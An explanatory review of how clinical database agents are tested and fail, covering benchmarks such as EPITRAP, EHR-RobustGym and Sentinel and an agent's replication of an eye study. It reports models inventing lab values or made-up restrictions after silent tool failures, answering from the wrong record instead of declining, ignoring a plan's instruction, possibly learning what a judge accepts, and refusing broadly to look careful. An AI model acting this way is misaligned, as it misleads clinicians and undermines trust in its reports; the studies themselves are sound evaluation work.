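Most tests of database agents compare a program's output with a reference answer. In EPITRAP, Ziletti and colleagues instead built each question around one error known to epidemiologists. The agent sees only the question. The graders also see a description of the obvious but wrong approach and of what a correct query must do to avoid it. The agent passes if its logic avoids the error by any method, and fails if it never runs a query.

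The questions come in two versions. One has 156 questions about records from US hospitals and clinics, stored in the table layout used by the data supplier, Optum. The other has 153 questions about data in the OMOP layout, which could not support the remaining three.

The agents worked through ASCENT, Bayer's system, which gives a model 31 tools for tasks such as inspecting tables, looking up medical codes and running SQL. The researchers compared them with a fixed pipeline that writes a query, fills in the codes, runs it and reports the result, with no chance to revise. They also varied the framework, the software that runs the agent's loop. These are some of the results:

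| Set-up | Optum layout | OMOP layout | Tool calls per question (Optum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 50% | 49% | 3.0 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Agent SDK | 75% | 75% | 9.4 |
| The same, told to reflect | 83% | 82% | 14.6 |
| The same, writing its own SQL | 76% | 84% | 16.8 |
| The same, writing its own SQL and told to reflect | 81% | 84% | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LangGraph | 75% | 75% | 6.4 |
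| gpt-oss-120b, LangGraph | 53% | 59% | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Strands | 38% | 47% | 3.5 |

Across ten set-ups with Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek, agents beat the fixed pipeline by an average of 26.7 points on the Optum layout (confidence interval 18.7 to 35.0) and 20.4 points on OMOP (13.3 to 27.5). This is good evidence that a capable agent can catch many silent errors if it can inspect intermediate results. For example, an agent that lists the units in a glucose column before applying a threshold can see that they are mixed, while the pipeline has no step for checking them.

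Being allowed to inspect the data did not clearly improve gpt-oss-120b's results. Its average was 3.0 points below the pipeline's on the Optum layout and 4.6 points above it on OMOP, and both confidence intervals include zero. It made only slightly more tool calls than the pipeline, so it probably did little inspection. The agents also had more computing time than the pipeline in most set-ups, and Ziletti and colleagues did not test a pipeline with the same budget.

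Sonnet 5 was about as accurate when it wrote its own SQL queries as when it used ASCENT's specialised SQL-writing tools. Without the tools, it made about twice as many calls but finished sooner. For a strong model, access to the data seems to matter more than help with writing SQL.

### Why the scores are an upper limit

Each EPITRAP question tests for only one error. A program that converts all glucose values correctly passes even if it then counts measurements instead of patients. If the grading is right, the share of fully correct programs is therefore at most the score, and probably lower.

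An agent can complete a task without a technical failure and still give the wrong answer. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 126 deliberately difficult tasks that combine MIMIC-IV tables with notes, heart tracings and images, and checks the intermediate steps as well as the answers. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex, completed 86.4% of the tasks without a technical failure, but it gave the right final answer to only 54.0% and passed every check on 29.4%.

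In ten other set-ups with smaller models, 111 of the 194 correct answers came from analyses that failed at least one check. Some of these agents chose the wrong clinical events but still produced the expected label. A correct test answer is therefore weak evidence that the same program would be right about another patient.

EPITRAP's grading has weaknesses too. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded every response, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided when they disagreed. The two graders disagreed on 18% of responses for the Optum layout and 13% for OMOP. In a set of 156 questions, 18% is about 28 responses, more than the difference of about 12 between scores of 75% and 83%.

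Opus 4.8 also powers ASCENT's SQL-writing tool for OMOP, so it sometimes judged queries it had written. No human graded the responses, so the study can't show how often all the graders missed the same error. Models also drafted the questions and grading rules, which the researchers then edited.

Grading software can contain silent errors. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes a scorer that returned a perfect 1.0 for precision or recall whenever the denominator was zero, and recommends showing "NA" instead. The same advice applies to a hospital program that calculates a rate for a group with no patients.

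### Asking the agent to reflect

Telling an agent to criticise its own interpretation, study design and result helped consistently only in the Claude Agent SDK, where it raised Sonnet 5's scores by 8 and 7 points when the model used the specialised SQL tools. In LangGraph the same model's scores did not change, and in Strands one score rose by 4 points while the other fell by 3. Across all set-ups, the instruction added a modest 27% to the number of tool calls and 13% to the running time.

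Ziletti and colleagues did not test why the frameworks differed, but the number of tool calls may partly explain it. On the Optum layout, reflection led Sonnet 5 to make about five more calls per question in the Claude Agent SDK, but only 0.5 more in LangGraph and 1.4 more in Strands. An agent that responds to its own criticism by querying the data again can discover a second unit, which it can't do by rereading its SQL. This is not the whole explanation, though, because with reflection DeepSeek made almost three more calls per question in LangGraph on OMOP and scored 4 points lower.

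Reflection can also introduce errors. *SCARE* (2025) gave models a question with a ready-made query and asked them to correct the query if necessary. When the query was already right, the most common failure was to change it into a wrong one. Telling a model to look for mistakes may encourage it to find ones that are not there. Asking for specific evidence, such as the number of rows in each unit, is safer than asking whether the answer is correct.

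### Failures in everyday use

Between 12 July and 21 September 2026, 36 people made 13,002 calls to ASCENT. Ziletti and colleagues reviewed the logged sessions and the users' reports and describe these failures:

- Queries used the wrong population, codes, starting date or unit, or counted billing records as if each were a separate hospital stay.
- Automatic code lists grew beyond the disease that the user meant, or looked complete but lacked codes that the database actually used.
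- Statistics from fields that were mostly empty described a small subset of patients as if it were the whole group.
- Results changed materially with the time window, the exclusions or the order of events, or because some patients had left the data early.

The researchers did not count how often each failure occurred, and they call the findings preliminary. But all the serious mistakes they saw came from queries that ran without an error and returned a believable number. They conclude that epidemiological plausibility replaced successful execution as the effective check. Warning signs included unexpected zeros, near-perfect matches, and counts that didn't fit what clinicians expected.

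The same researchers say that routine descriptive questions are largely automated, with over 95% of answers correct. That figure comes from Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested five models on 109 questions in four set-ups. It is compatible with the pipeline's score of about 50% on EPITRAP, because every EPITRAP question contains a trap. A system's accuracy in practice depends on how often its users ask questions with a hidden choice in them, and users may not notice when they do.

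### State the definition before querying

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi give the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could refer to the patient's age at diagnosis or today, and each reading needs a different query. In their method, a model lists such ambiguities, scores the question's ambiguity from 0 to 1, and picks the most plausible reading. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.1, usually within three rounds. The user can then edit the restated question before the system writes any SQL.

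For the invented patient, the question could be restated as "During this hospital stay, was any creatinine result at least 0.3 mg/dL above the lowest result of the preceding 48 hours, after converting all results to mg/dL?" A program that drops results in µmol/L clearly does not answer this question, though it seems to answer "Did the patient have a kidney injury?"

Real questions need clarification more often than test questions do. In the study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, the agent asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that users wrote freely, but only 1.8% of the prepared ones. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 36% were about which patients to include, 24% about how to calculate a measure, and 19% about what to count or how to group it.

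If the question doesn't define a term, even a good model has to guess. In *M3* (2025), another test on MIMIC-IV, both Claude Sonnet 4 and the small model gpt-oss-20B used the time patients left where the reference query used the time they arrived. Another reference query counted only tests done after dialysis, a condition that the question didn't clearly state and that more checking of the program could not have supplied.

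Once the definition is written down, a reviewer can match each phrase in it to a line of the query. *SQLens* (2025) has a model do this and label each match as confident or not. If a question is about active employees and the query has no condition on employment status, the system raises a warning. A reviewer can also check each line of the query against the question. The 30-day limit in *EHR-Complex* matches no phrase in the question, so somebody must have added it.

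### Count rows, units and gaps

A program should report how many rows remain after each filter. For the faulty kidney-injury program, the counts would be:

```
Creatinine results during the stay    4
Results in mg/dL                      3
Pairs of results within 48 hours      3
```

The fall from 4 to 3 shows that the program dropped a result, and a reviewer can ask why. A rise in the count can also reveal an error. If a patient has five blood tests and ten diagnoses during one stay, joining the two tables produces 50 rows, and a program that counts rows will count each diagnosis five times. Comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct patients reveals this.

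Zhu and colleagues also recommend recomputing group sizes and time limits, because a program that finishes normally may have used the wrong visit. In 83% of the 1,010 runs they examined in detail, the first failure was choosing the wrong admission, ICU stay or examination. Their checks run in a fixed order, so that figure doesn't include later mistakes in the same runs.

The program should next count the results in each unit and the missing values. A table with one line per unit would show three creatinine results in mg/dL and one in µmol/L. For missing values, the program should give the share of patients who have any entry in the field. If only 8% of patients have a recorded smoking status, an average over those patients is weak evidence about the other 92%. Likewise, a diagnosis may be absent because nobody recorded it.

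Developers can turn some of these checks into rules that stop the program:

```
if len(kept) != len(rows):
    raise ValueError(f"{len(rows) - len(kept)} results dropped")
```

*From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, proposes having software check every action of a clinical agent against written rules. For example, the software would reject a query that treats the code for a measurement as the code for a disease, a mistake that now usually goes unnoticed. They have not built the system. Somebody would have to write and maintain the rules, which would catch only the mistakes their writers thought of.

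### Test boundary cases and compare with a known figure

Small made-up cases can show whether a program follows its definition when a slight difference changes the answer. The table lists five such cases for the original program from the second section, which converts units correctly.

| Creatinine results | Correct answer | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg/dL, then 124 µmol/L after 36 hours | Rise meets the criterion | The rise |
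| 1.0, then 1.4 mg/dL after exactly 48 hours | Rise meets the criterion | The rise |
| 1.0, then 1.4 mg/dL after 48 hours and 1 minute | Does not meet the 48-hour criterion | Nothing |
| 1.1, then 1.4 mg/dL after 24 hours | Rise meets the criterion | Nothing |
| A single result of 1.4 mg/dL | Not enough data to say | Nothing |

The program gave the right answer for the invented patient but fails the last two tests. In the fourth case, the computer's binary arithmetic puts the difference just below 0.3. Rounding the difference to six decimal places before comparing it fixes this. In the fifth, the program prints nothing, just as it does for a patient with stable kidneys, so it needs a separate message for missing data.

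Boundary tests check the program's logic but not whether it found the right data. To check the data, a reviewer can compare the result with a figure from another source, such as the hospital's annual count of patients with gout or a published rate. ASCENT has a tool that compares an answer with the medical literature. Its users also ran the same analysis on different databases, and when the estimates diverged, they looked for differences in who was eligible and how each database recorded care.

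A mismatch does not prove that the program is wrong, because a hospital can differ from the published average. A wrong program can also give a plausible answer, such as 0.2 mg/dL for the invented patient, where only the row count reveals the error. Plausibility checks work best for finding large errors in results for groups of patients, such as a count of 771 where a clinician expected a few hundred.

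### Have an expert read the query

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a system that sometimes misread doses in clinical notes and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with clinical documentation could spot the error. The developers then made Scout copy medication details word for word and prohibited dose calculations.

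Experts cannot read every query, so Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested a way to choose the riskiest ones. Their system writes several interpretations of a question, generates three queries for each and compares the results. If the interpretations differ from one another, the question is ambiguous and the user should clarify it. If one interpretation leads to different results, the model is unstable and a person should review the query. The researchers split 2,180 answers at the median of each measure, which gave four groups of roughly equal size:

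| Interpretations | Results for the same interpretation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 1.5% |
| Different | Similar | 3.3% |
| Similar | Different | 3.8% |
| Different | Different | 8.9% |

The last group has a quarter of the answers but 51% of the errors. Reviewing only that group would catch twice as many errors as reviewing a random quarter, but it would still miss nearly half. The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, such as always filtering by mg/dL. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors seemed to be consistent in this way.

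Queries need review even when users trust the answers. Ten of the 14 physicians in the study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues trusted the conversational system more than a version that answered each question separately, and none trusted it less. Yet 28% of the conversational answers that the researchers checked were wrong. Most of the physicians had little experience with SQL, so they could judge whether a number looked reasonable but could not easily tell whether the query matched their question. A reviewer needs to be able to judge both, or two people have to read the query together. Reviewers should also read the definitions from earlier in the conversation, since the latest query may depend on a patient group that the agent defined incorrectly several questions earlier.

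## Declining to answer when the record does not support one

A program can match every phrase of a question and still return nothing. The agent then has to work out whether the empty result is the answer, a sign that the search failed, or a reason to decline.

### What an empty result can mean

Suppose a doctor asks how much insulin a patient received on day 2, and the query returns no rows. There are at least four possible explanations:

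| Explanation | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The event did not happen | Nurses gave no insulin | See whether the same table lists the patient's other drugs for that day |
| Nobody recorded it | The patient injected their own insulin | Search the notes, though they may not mention it either |
| Staff recorded it elsewhere | The ICU entered an insulin infusion in another table | Search every table that can contain drugs |
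| The query was wrong | It used the wrong hospital stay or drug name | Run it for a drug that the patient certainly received |

Only the first explanation justifies telling the doctor that the patient received no insulin. Even then, the record shows only that nobody documented a dose, so "no insulin dose recorded on day 2" is the safer wording.

When a sound search finds no doses in the record, the right response also depends on the question. The search supports the answer 0 if the doctor asks how many doses the record contains. But if the doctor asks how large the first dose was, there is no value to report, and "0 units" would be wrong.

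Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, warned their agents that an empty result may come from a wrong query or time window. Under the scoring rules of *EHR-RobustGym*, an empty result counts as evidence only if the query covered the right patient, stay and period. A query that crashed or returned a cut-off list does not count. But an agent should not keep searching until it finds something, because an empty answer is correct for about 24% of the questions in *FHIR-AgentBench*.

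### Unanswerable questions and false premises

Some questions have no answer in a database, whichever patient they are about. *SCARE* includes a question about a patient's address, which the database does not contain. A model still wrote a query that ran, by selecting the column for where the patient was admitted from and renaming it "address". Other questions require something that SQL cannot do, such as predicting a patient's future. An agent can reject both kinds by reading the schema, without looking at any patient's data.

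Other questions fit the schema but assume something untrue of the patient. A database may have columns for insulin and potassium, and a doctor may ask what insulin dose followed a high potassium result, but the patient may not have received a dose. The agent has to query the patient's record to find this out.

Even the first kind is hard to reject without also rejecting answerable questions. In *SCARE*, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 93.0% of the unanswerable questions when a separate step classified each question first, but it also rejected about a fifth of the answerable ones. When the model classified the question and checked the query in a single step, it rejected fewer than 3% of the answerable questions but identified only 70.7% of the unanswerable ones.

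Both methods missed about two thirds of the ambiguous questions, which the user needed to clarify. For the question "Albumin?", a model whose query returned nothing might rewrite the query until it returned something, even if only the name of the test.

A record can also contain all the relevant data and still not settle a medical question. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, therefore allow four verdicts: yes, no, lack of data, and medically ambiguous. One of their 25 scenarios concerns intensive-care patients who had a CT scan. The agent has to decide whether acute kidney injury followed within 48 hours:

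| Verdict | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Yes | At least one creatinine result in the 48 hours is 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline, or 1.5 times the baseline |
| No | At least two results in the 48 hours, and none of them is that high |
| Lack of data | No usable baseline, no clear scan time, or too few results |
| Medically ambiguous | The patient is on long-term dialysis, or the earlier results vary too much to give a clear baseline |

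One high creatinine result is enough to answer "yes", but the agent can't answer "no" from one normal result because creatinine might have peaked when nobody was testing.

Experts can disagree about when to decline to answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* took its correct verdicts from a majority vote of three models, and a clinician agreed with the majority in 64 of 70 sampled cases. In a separate sample of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other on 80%.

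### Pairs of questions that differ in one condition

*EHR-RobustGym* (September 2026) tests whether agents notice a false premise. It contains 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, 4,478 for training and 1,008 for testing. The two questions in a pair have the same clinical purpose but differ in one condition, and the record supports an answer to only one of them. For the other, the agent should return NULL, the database term for "no value". The researchers changed only the questions, not the data.

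They define three levels of missing evidence:

```
Record level:  D[u] = ∅
Value level:   v is empty, or v ≠ v_q
Query level:   C ≠ ∅, but φ(c) = 0 for every c in C
```

A health record can fail to support an answer at three levels. At the record level, the database has no entry for something the question needs, such as a hospital stay or a procedure. At the value level, the entry exists, but its value is missing or contradicts the one the question assumes. At the query level, the entries and values exist, but no combination of them meets the question's conditions, such as two events happening in a certain order.

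GPT-5.4 made one of these mistakes at each level:

| Level | Question | What the record shows | GPT-5.4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | When did the hospital document a certain heart test for the second time? | It documented the test once | The date of the only test, which was second in a list of different procedures |
| Value | What was the dose in the second insulin entry, marked as given? | The second entry is marked as not given | 2 units, from the third entry |
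| Query | What was the first potassium result in the patient's first hospital stay, which included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation? | The diagnosis belongs to the second stay | 4.3 mEq/L, from the second stay |

All three answers were real values from the right patient's record, and every program ran without an error. The model had found that the first stay lacked the diagnosis, but it answered from the second stay instead of declining.

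A longer record may contain more details that come close to answering a question but don't answer it. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that were never mentioned in a patient's conversations with doctors. The models declined to answer 88% to 99% of the time when they saw only the latest visit, but 70% to 91% of the time when they saw the full history.

### A dose that came too early

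In another example from *EHR-RobustGym*, the agent has to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0 mmol/L. Doctors can use insulin to treat high potassium because it moves potassium from the blood into cells. The record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00, and an agent might report that dose. But the first potassium result above 6.0 came at 10:00, and the patient received no insulin after that, so the correct answer is NULL.

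The program below applies the time condition, with an invented potassium value of 6.4:

```
potassium = [("10:00", 6.4)]
insulin = [("09:00", 10)]

high = min(t for t, value in potassium if value > 6.0)
later = [(t, units) for t, units in insulin if t > high]
print("First potassium above 6.0:", high)
print("All insulin doses:", insulin)
print("Doses after that result:", later)
```

It prints:

```
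First potassium above 6.0: 10:00
All insulin doses: [('09:00', 10)]
Doses after that result: []
```

The last line alone could mean that the search for insulin had failed. The other two lines show that the search found a dose, but that it came too early. They also let the agent tell the doctor, when it declines to answer, that the only recorded dose came an hour before the high result.

### How often agents notice

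On average, seven models tested without extra training answered 62.2% of the supported questions correctly, but handled only 37.9% of the unsupported ones correctly. To handle an unsupported question correctly, an agent had to run queries whose output showed why there was no answer, and then return NULL. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged that evidence.

| Model | Supported questions, success | Unsupported questions, success | Unsupported questions, declined | Refusals with sufficient evidence |
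|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 81% | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had similar success on unsupported questions for opposite reasons. Claude seldom declined but usually had good evidence when it did, while GPT-4.1 declined four times in five, mostly without establishing why. The table does not rank the models fairly, because GPT-5.4 used its highest reasoning setting while Claude ran with extended reasoning off. Newer models may also do better.

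Query-level questions were the hardest for all seven models. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.8% of the value-level questions and 58.3% of the record-level ones, but only 43.2% at the query level, where it had to check how several entries related to one another.

Part of the overall gap comes from a reporting rule. The prompt required agents to withhold any group result based on fewer than five qualifying patients or stays. In 260 of the 1,008 unsupported test questions, one to four patients or stays qualified, so the agent had to withhold a result it could have calculated. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 21.5% of these.

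But the gap also appears in questions about single patients, where the rule does not apply. On these questions, success fell from 88.5% to 65.5% for GPT-5.4, from 94.8% to 78.6% for Gemini and from 76.2% to 35.7% for Claude.

### Prompting and training

The researchers first tried adding one sentence to the prompt, instructing the agent to check carefully for supporting evidence before answering. On unsupported questions, this raised Claude's success by 6.1 points and Gemini's by 3.2, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.5. The small effect makes sense if the agents were already treating what they had found as supporting evidence.

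Training helped much more. The researchers first had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, imitate 1,000 successful runs by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each of 1,000 further questions eight times and received a reward only for success.

| Qwen3-14B | Supported questions | Unsupported questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| After imitation | 42.4% | 34.7% |
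| After reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 62.6% |

The trained model did better on unsupported questions than any of the seven larger models, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini remained ahead on supported ones. It did about as well on question types the researchers had kept out of training, so it had not simply memorised the templates. But the same judge graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain on unsupported questions may come from learning what that judge accepts.

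The method also works better for some models than others. The same reinforcement learning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores after imitation learning from 52.5% to 25.1% and from 31.8% to 23.1%. A different reinforcement-learning method raised Qwen3-14B's score on the harder *EHR-Complex* questions only from 6.8% to 9.0%.

### Declining when confidence is low

An agent can also decline because it has low confidence in its answer, even if the record contains the right one. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (Song, Jeong and Sung, 2025) describes TrustEHRAgent, which adds confidence ratings to EHRAgent's loop of writing and repairing programs. The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 10 each time it writes code. After it reaches an answer, the same model reads the question, the steps, the ratings and the answer, and gives an overall mark from 0 to 4.

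The software does not use only the mark that the model writes. It takes the probability P(i) that the model assigned to each possible mark i and calculates an average, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
C = (0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4)) / 4
```

If the model gives a 50% probability to a mark of 4, 30% to 3 and 20% to 2, then C is 3.3 / 4, or about 0.83. The agent answers if C is at least a chosen threshold, τ, and otherwise declines.

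To measure the benefit, Song, Jeong and Sung define "hallucination-controlled accuracy", which limits how many of the agent's answers may be wrong:

```
HCAcc@k% = the highest value, over all thresholds τ, of
           correct answers given / all questions
           subject to
           wrong answers given / all answers given ≤ (100 - k) / 100
```

HCAcc@70%, for example, is the largest share of all questions that the agent can answer correctly while at most 30% of the answers it gives are wrong. HCAcc@0% sets no limit and equals ordinary accuracy. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini on 580 questions per database:

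| | @0% | @50% | @70% | @90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustEHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 62.1% | 62.1% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| Python agent with the same ratings, MIMIC-III | 48.0% | 44.1% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustEHRAgent, eICU | 59.8% | 59.8% | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| Python agent with the same ratings, eICU | 40.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two figures for TrustEHRAgent are equal because fewer than half of its answers were wrong, so it met the 50% limit without declining any questions. At the 90% limit, it could answer only about 19 of the 580 MIMIC-III questions correctly. Its ratings partly separated good answers from bad ones, but not well enough for a hospital that tolerates at most one wrong answer in ten.

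Even these figures are optimistic, because the metric uses the threshold that works best once the correct answers are known, whereas a hospital would have to set it beforehand. The questions also come from Shi and colleagues' test of EHRAgent, which left out every question with an empty answer. The study therefore shows that an agent can withhold some wrong answers, but does not show whether it can recognise a question that has no answer.

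One of the study's examples shows how little a refusal can achieve. The agent was asked what "ac embl internl jug vein" stood for. It searched three times, its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40, and it declined to answer. But its proposed answer was "No result found", so the doctor would have learned nothing either way. The correct answer, a blood clot in the internal jugular veins, was in the database, so a better search would have helped more than a refusal.

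### Reading confidence from the agent's steps

A model's rating of its own work can be wrong for the same reason as the work itself. Song, Ward and colleagues therefore trained two small text classifiers to read an agent's trajectory, meaning its reasoning, queries, error messages and results. One estimates whether the question can be answered from the database, and the other estimates whether the agent's answer is correct. Their system, Sentinel, can refuse a question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway through or withhold the finished answer.

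They score it with the Reliability Score, which comes from *TrustSQL* (2024) and gives each question one of three values:

```
+1   a correct answer, or a refusal of an unanswerable question
 0   a refusal of an answerable question
-λ   a wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question
```

The number λ states how many correct answers it takes to make up for one mistake. It also determines how confident the system should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns p - λ(1 - p) on average, while withholding it earns 0 if the question is answerable. Answering is therefore worthwhile if

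```
p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)
```

The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.8 when λ is 4, and 0.9 when λ is 9. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that answers rated at 80% are correct about 80% of the time. The raw classifier was overconfident, so the researchers corrected its estimates using a separate set of questions.

The results for GPT-4o-mini show a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. The table scales these results to 1,000 questions, about 29 of which are unanswerable.

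| | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 840 | 403 | 437 | -0.02 | -1.34 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 380 | 277 | 103 | +0.21 | -0.11 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 170 | 146 | 24 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The scores of -0.11 and +0.15 are calculated from the other figures, assuming the system refuses all 29 unanswerable questions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 79 wrong answers but also withholds 131 correct ones. This makes the overall result worse if a wrong answer counts against the system as much as a correct one counts for it, but better if a wrong answer counts four times as much.

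For GPT-4o, Sentinel raised the score from +0.08 to +0.24 when λ was 1. The agent answered 55% of the questions instead of 84%, and 69% of its answers were correct instead of 54%. When λ was 9, the score rose from -3.02 to +0.03, but only because the system refused almost everything. Those refusals are a useful sign that the agent was not good enough for such high stakes, but they leave the doctor without an answer.

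The gains also depend on how strictly the researchers mark the answers. They used a model to mark answers correct if they matched the reference in meaning. When λ is 1, GPT-4o's lead over refusing every question shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03 if only exact matches count.

Sentinel's early refusals were also easy to get right. The unanswerable questions came from about 16 short templates, so a simple program could recognise most of them by their wording. Questions like the one about insulin and potassium would be much harder to recognise because their wording looks normal.

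It is unclear whether the method would work for current models. It was best at detecting mistakes by weak agents, whose trajectories were full of error messages, and worse with GPT-4o. Song, Ward and colleagues expect it to become less effective as agents produce fewer error messages when they fail. In *EHR-RobustGym*, GPT-5.4 already failed on 42.4% of the unsupported questions without a single program error.

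### Why refusing more is not enough

An agent can look careful just by declining more often. Declining every question without reading any records scores only +0.03 in Sentinel's test because so few of the questions are unanswerable. The same strategy would score +0.20 to +0.33 in the benchmark's own test sets, where 20% to 33% of the questions are unanswerable.

Requiring evidence removes part of this reward. In *EHR-RobustGym*, an agent that returns NULL without running a query gets no credit, and GPT-4.1's 81% refusal rate earned it a success rate of only 28.5%. But evidence alone is not sufficient, as an experiment with Qwen3-8B shows. The researchers trained three copies of the model on 1,000 successful runs each, with different mixes of questions:

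| Questions in the training runs | Supported questions, success | Unsupported questions, success |
|---|---|---|
| Supported only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Unsupported only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

The second copy scored far higher than the others on unsupported questions, even though it had to provide evidence. It would have ranked first on a test with only such questions, but the paired questions show that it was useless, because it could not answer any that had an answer.

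Where no pairs exist, a developer can report two error rates together. Chatrath and colleagues measure how often a system gives a definite verdict when it should have declined, and how often it declines when a definite verdict was possible. Declining more often lowers the first rate but raises the second. In all 16 systems they tested, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first rate was higher, so current agents still decline too rarely.

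## Carrying computed results into the written answer

After a program runs, the model still has to turn the output into a written answer, and it can misstate a number that the program computed correctly. For the invented patient, the kidney-injury program printed "1.40 mg/dL, up 0.40 in 36 h". Each sentence below misreports that output.

| Sentence in the answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Creatinine rose by 0.04 mg/dL in 36 hours." | The model misquoted the number |
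| "Creatinine reached 1.40." | The unit is missing |
| "Creatinine rose by 0.40 mg/dL because of dehydration." | The program did not look for a cause |
| "Creatinine rose by 0.40 mg/dL and eGFR fell to 52." | Nobody computed an eGFR |

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a model adding a cause. The model summarised an intensive-care patient's notes and wrote that the patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, staff had put in the breathing tube for a procedure.

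Invented numbers are a particular risk when a tool fails without reporting it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 688 values, such as a patient's haemoglobin, using tools that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without support or blamed a made-up restriction. When the tool reported an error, no answers were dishonest. When it reported "ok" but the value was missing, damaged or hidden, between 3.5% and 45.3% of answers were dishonest, depending on the type of failure. Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

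### An agent repeats a published eye study

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, followed an agent from the analysis plan to the written conclusions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated with injections between 2008 and 2020 for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. An earlier paper had analysed the same data, so the researchers could compare the agent's results and programs with published ones.

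The analysis measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a chart. It had three outcomes: how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to fall to 35.

The agent worked in three modes. In Chat it could not run programs by itself, in Code it ran them on the user's computer, and in Cowork it could also choose the programming language and strategy. Of the three prompts, A asked only for research questions, B gave the aims and asked the agent to write and carry out a plan, and C supplied the plan. Three repetitions of each combination of mode and prompt made 27 runs. Eighteen included an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

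The simplest statistic was the median time to each outcome, or the time by which half the eyes had reached it. The agent estimated it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which allows for patients who leave the study early. The medians were almost identical across all finished runs: 2.03 or 2.04 years to reach 70 letters, 0.54 years staying there, and 8.65 or 8.66 years to fall to 35 letters.

Despite this agreement, the agent analysed the wrong number of eyes for the first outcome in all six Chat and Code runs with prompt B (5,794 instead of 5,978). It had used "more than" where the rule was "at least", which dropped the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. One Cowork run was also 184 eyes short. Repeating the analysis and comparing the results would not have exposed the error, because the repetitions shared it. With prompt C, which spelled out the eligibility rules, seven of the eight finished runs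 had the right number of eyes.

The other two statistics come from a Cox model, a formula that relates several factors to how soon an event happens. The published hazard ratio of 1.434 means that, among eyes that had not yet reached 70 letters, an eye that started with five more letters was about 43% more likely to reach 70 at any given moment. Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes for which the model correctly predicts which one reaches the outcome first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

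| Analysis | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 | |
| Prompt B, Code, all three runs | 5,794 | 1.44 (reported as 1.075 per letter) | 0.749 | Lost 184 eyes |
| Prompt B, Cowork, second run | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 | Included the injection count |
| Prompt C, Code, second run | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 | Included the injection count |
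| Prompt C, Cowork, second run | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 | Split the follow-up into too many intervals |

All eight finished runs included the number of injections in the formula, although the plan in prompt C instructed the agent to leave it out and explained why. An eye that takes longer to improve has time to receive more injections, so the count partly reflects the outcome, which is one reason to exclude it. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of the runs but stayed at about 1.43, the correct value, in the other four. A correct hazard ratio therefore did not show that the agent had followed the plan.

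The concordance of 0.867 is more misleading because it looks like an improvement. In that run, the agent switched from R, the language of the published analysis, to Python and split the eyes' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. Counting the rows reveals this discrepancy, which can't be detected from the inflated concordance alone.

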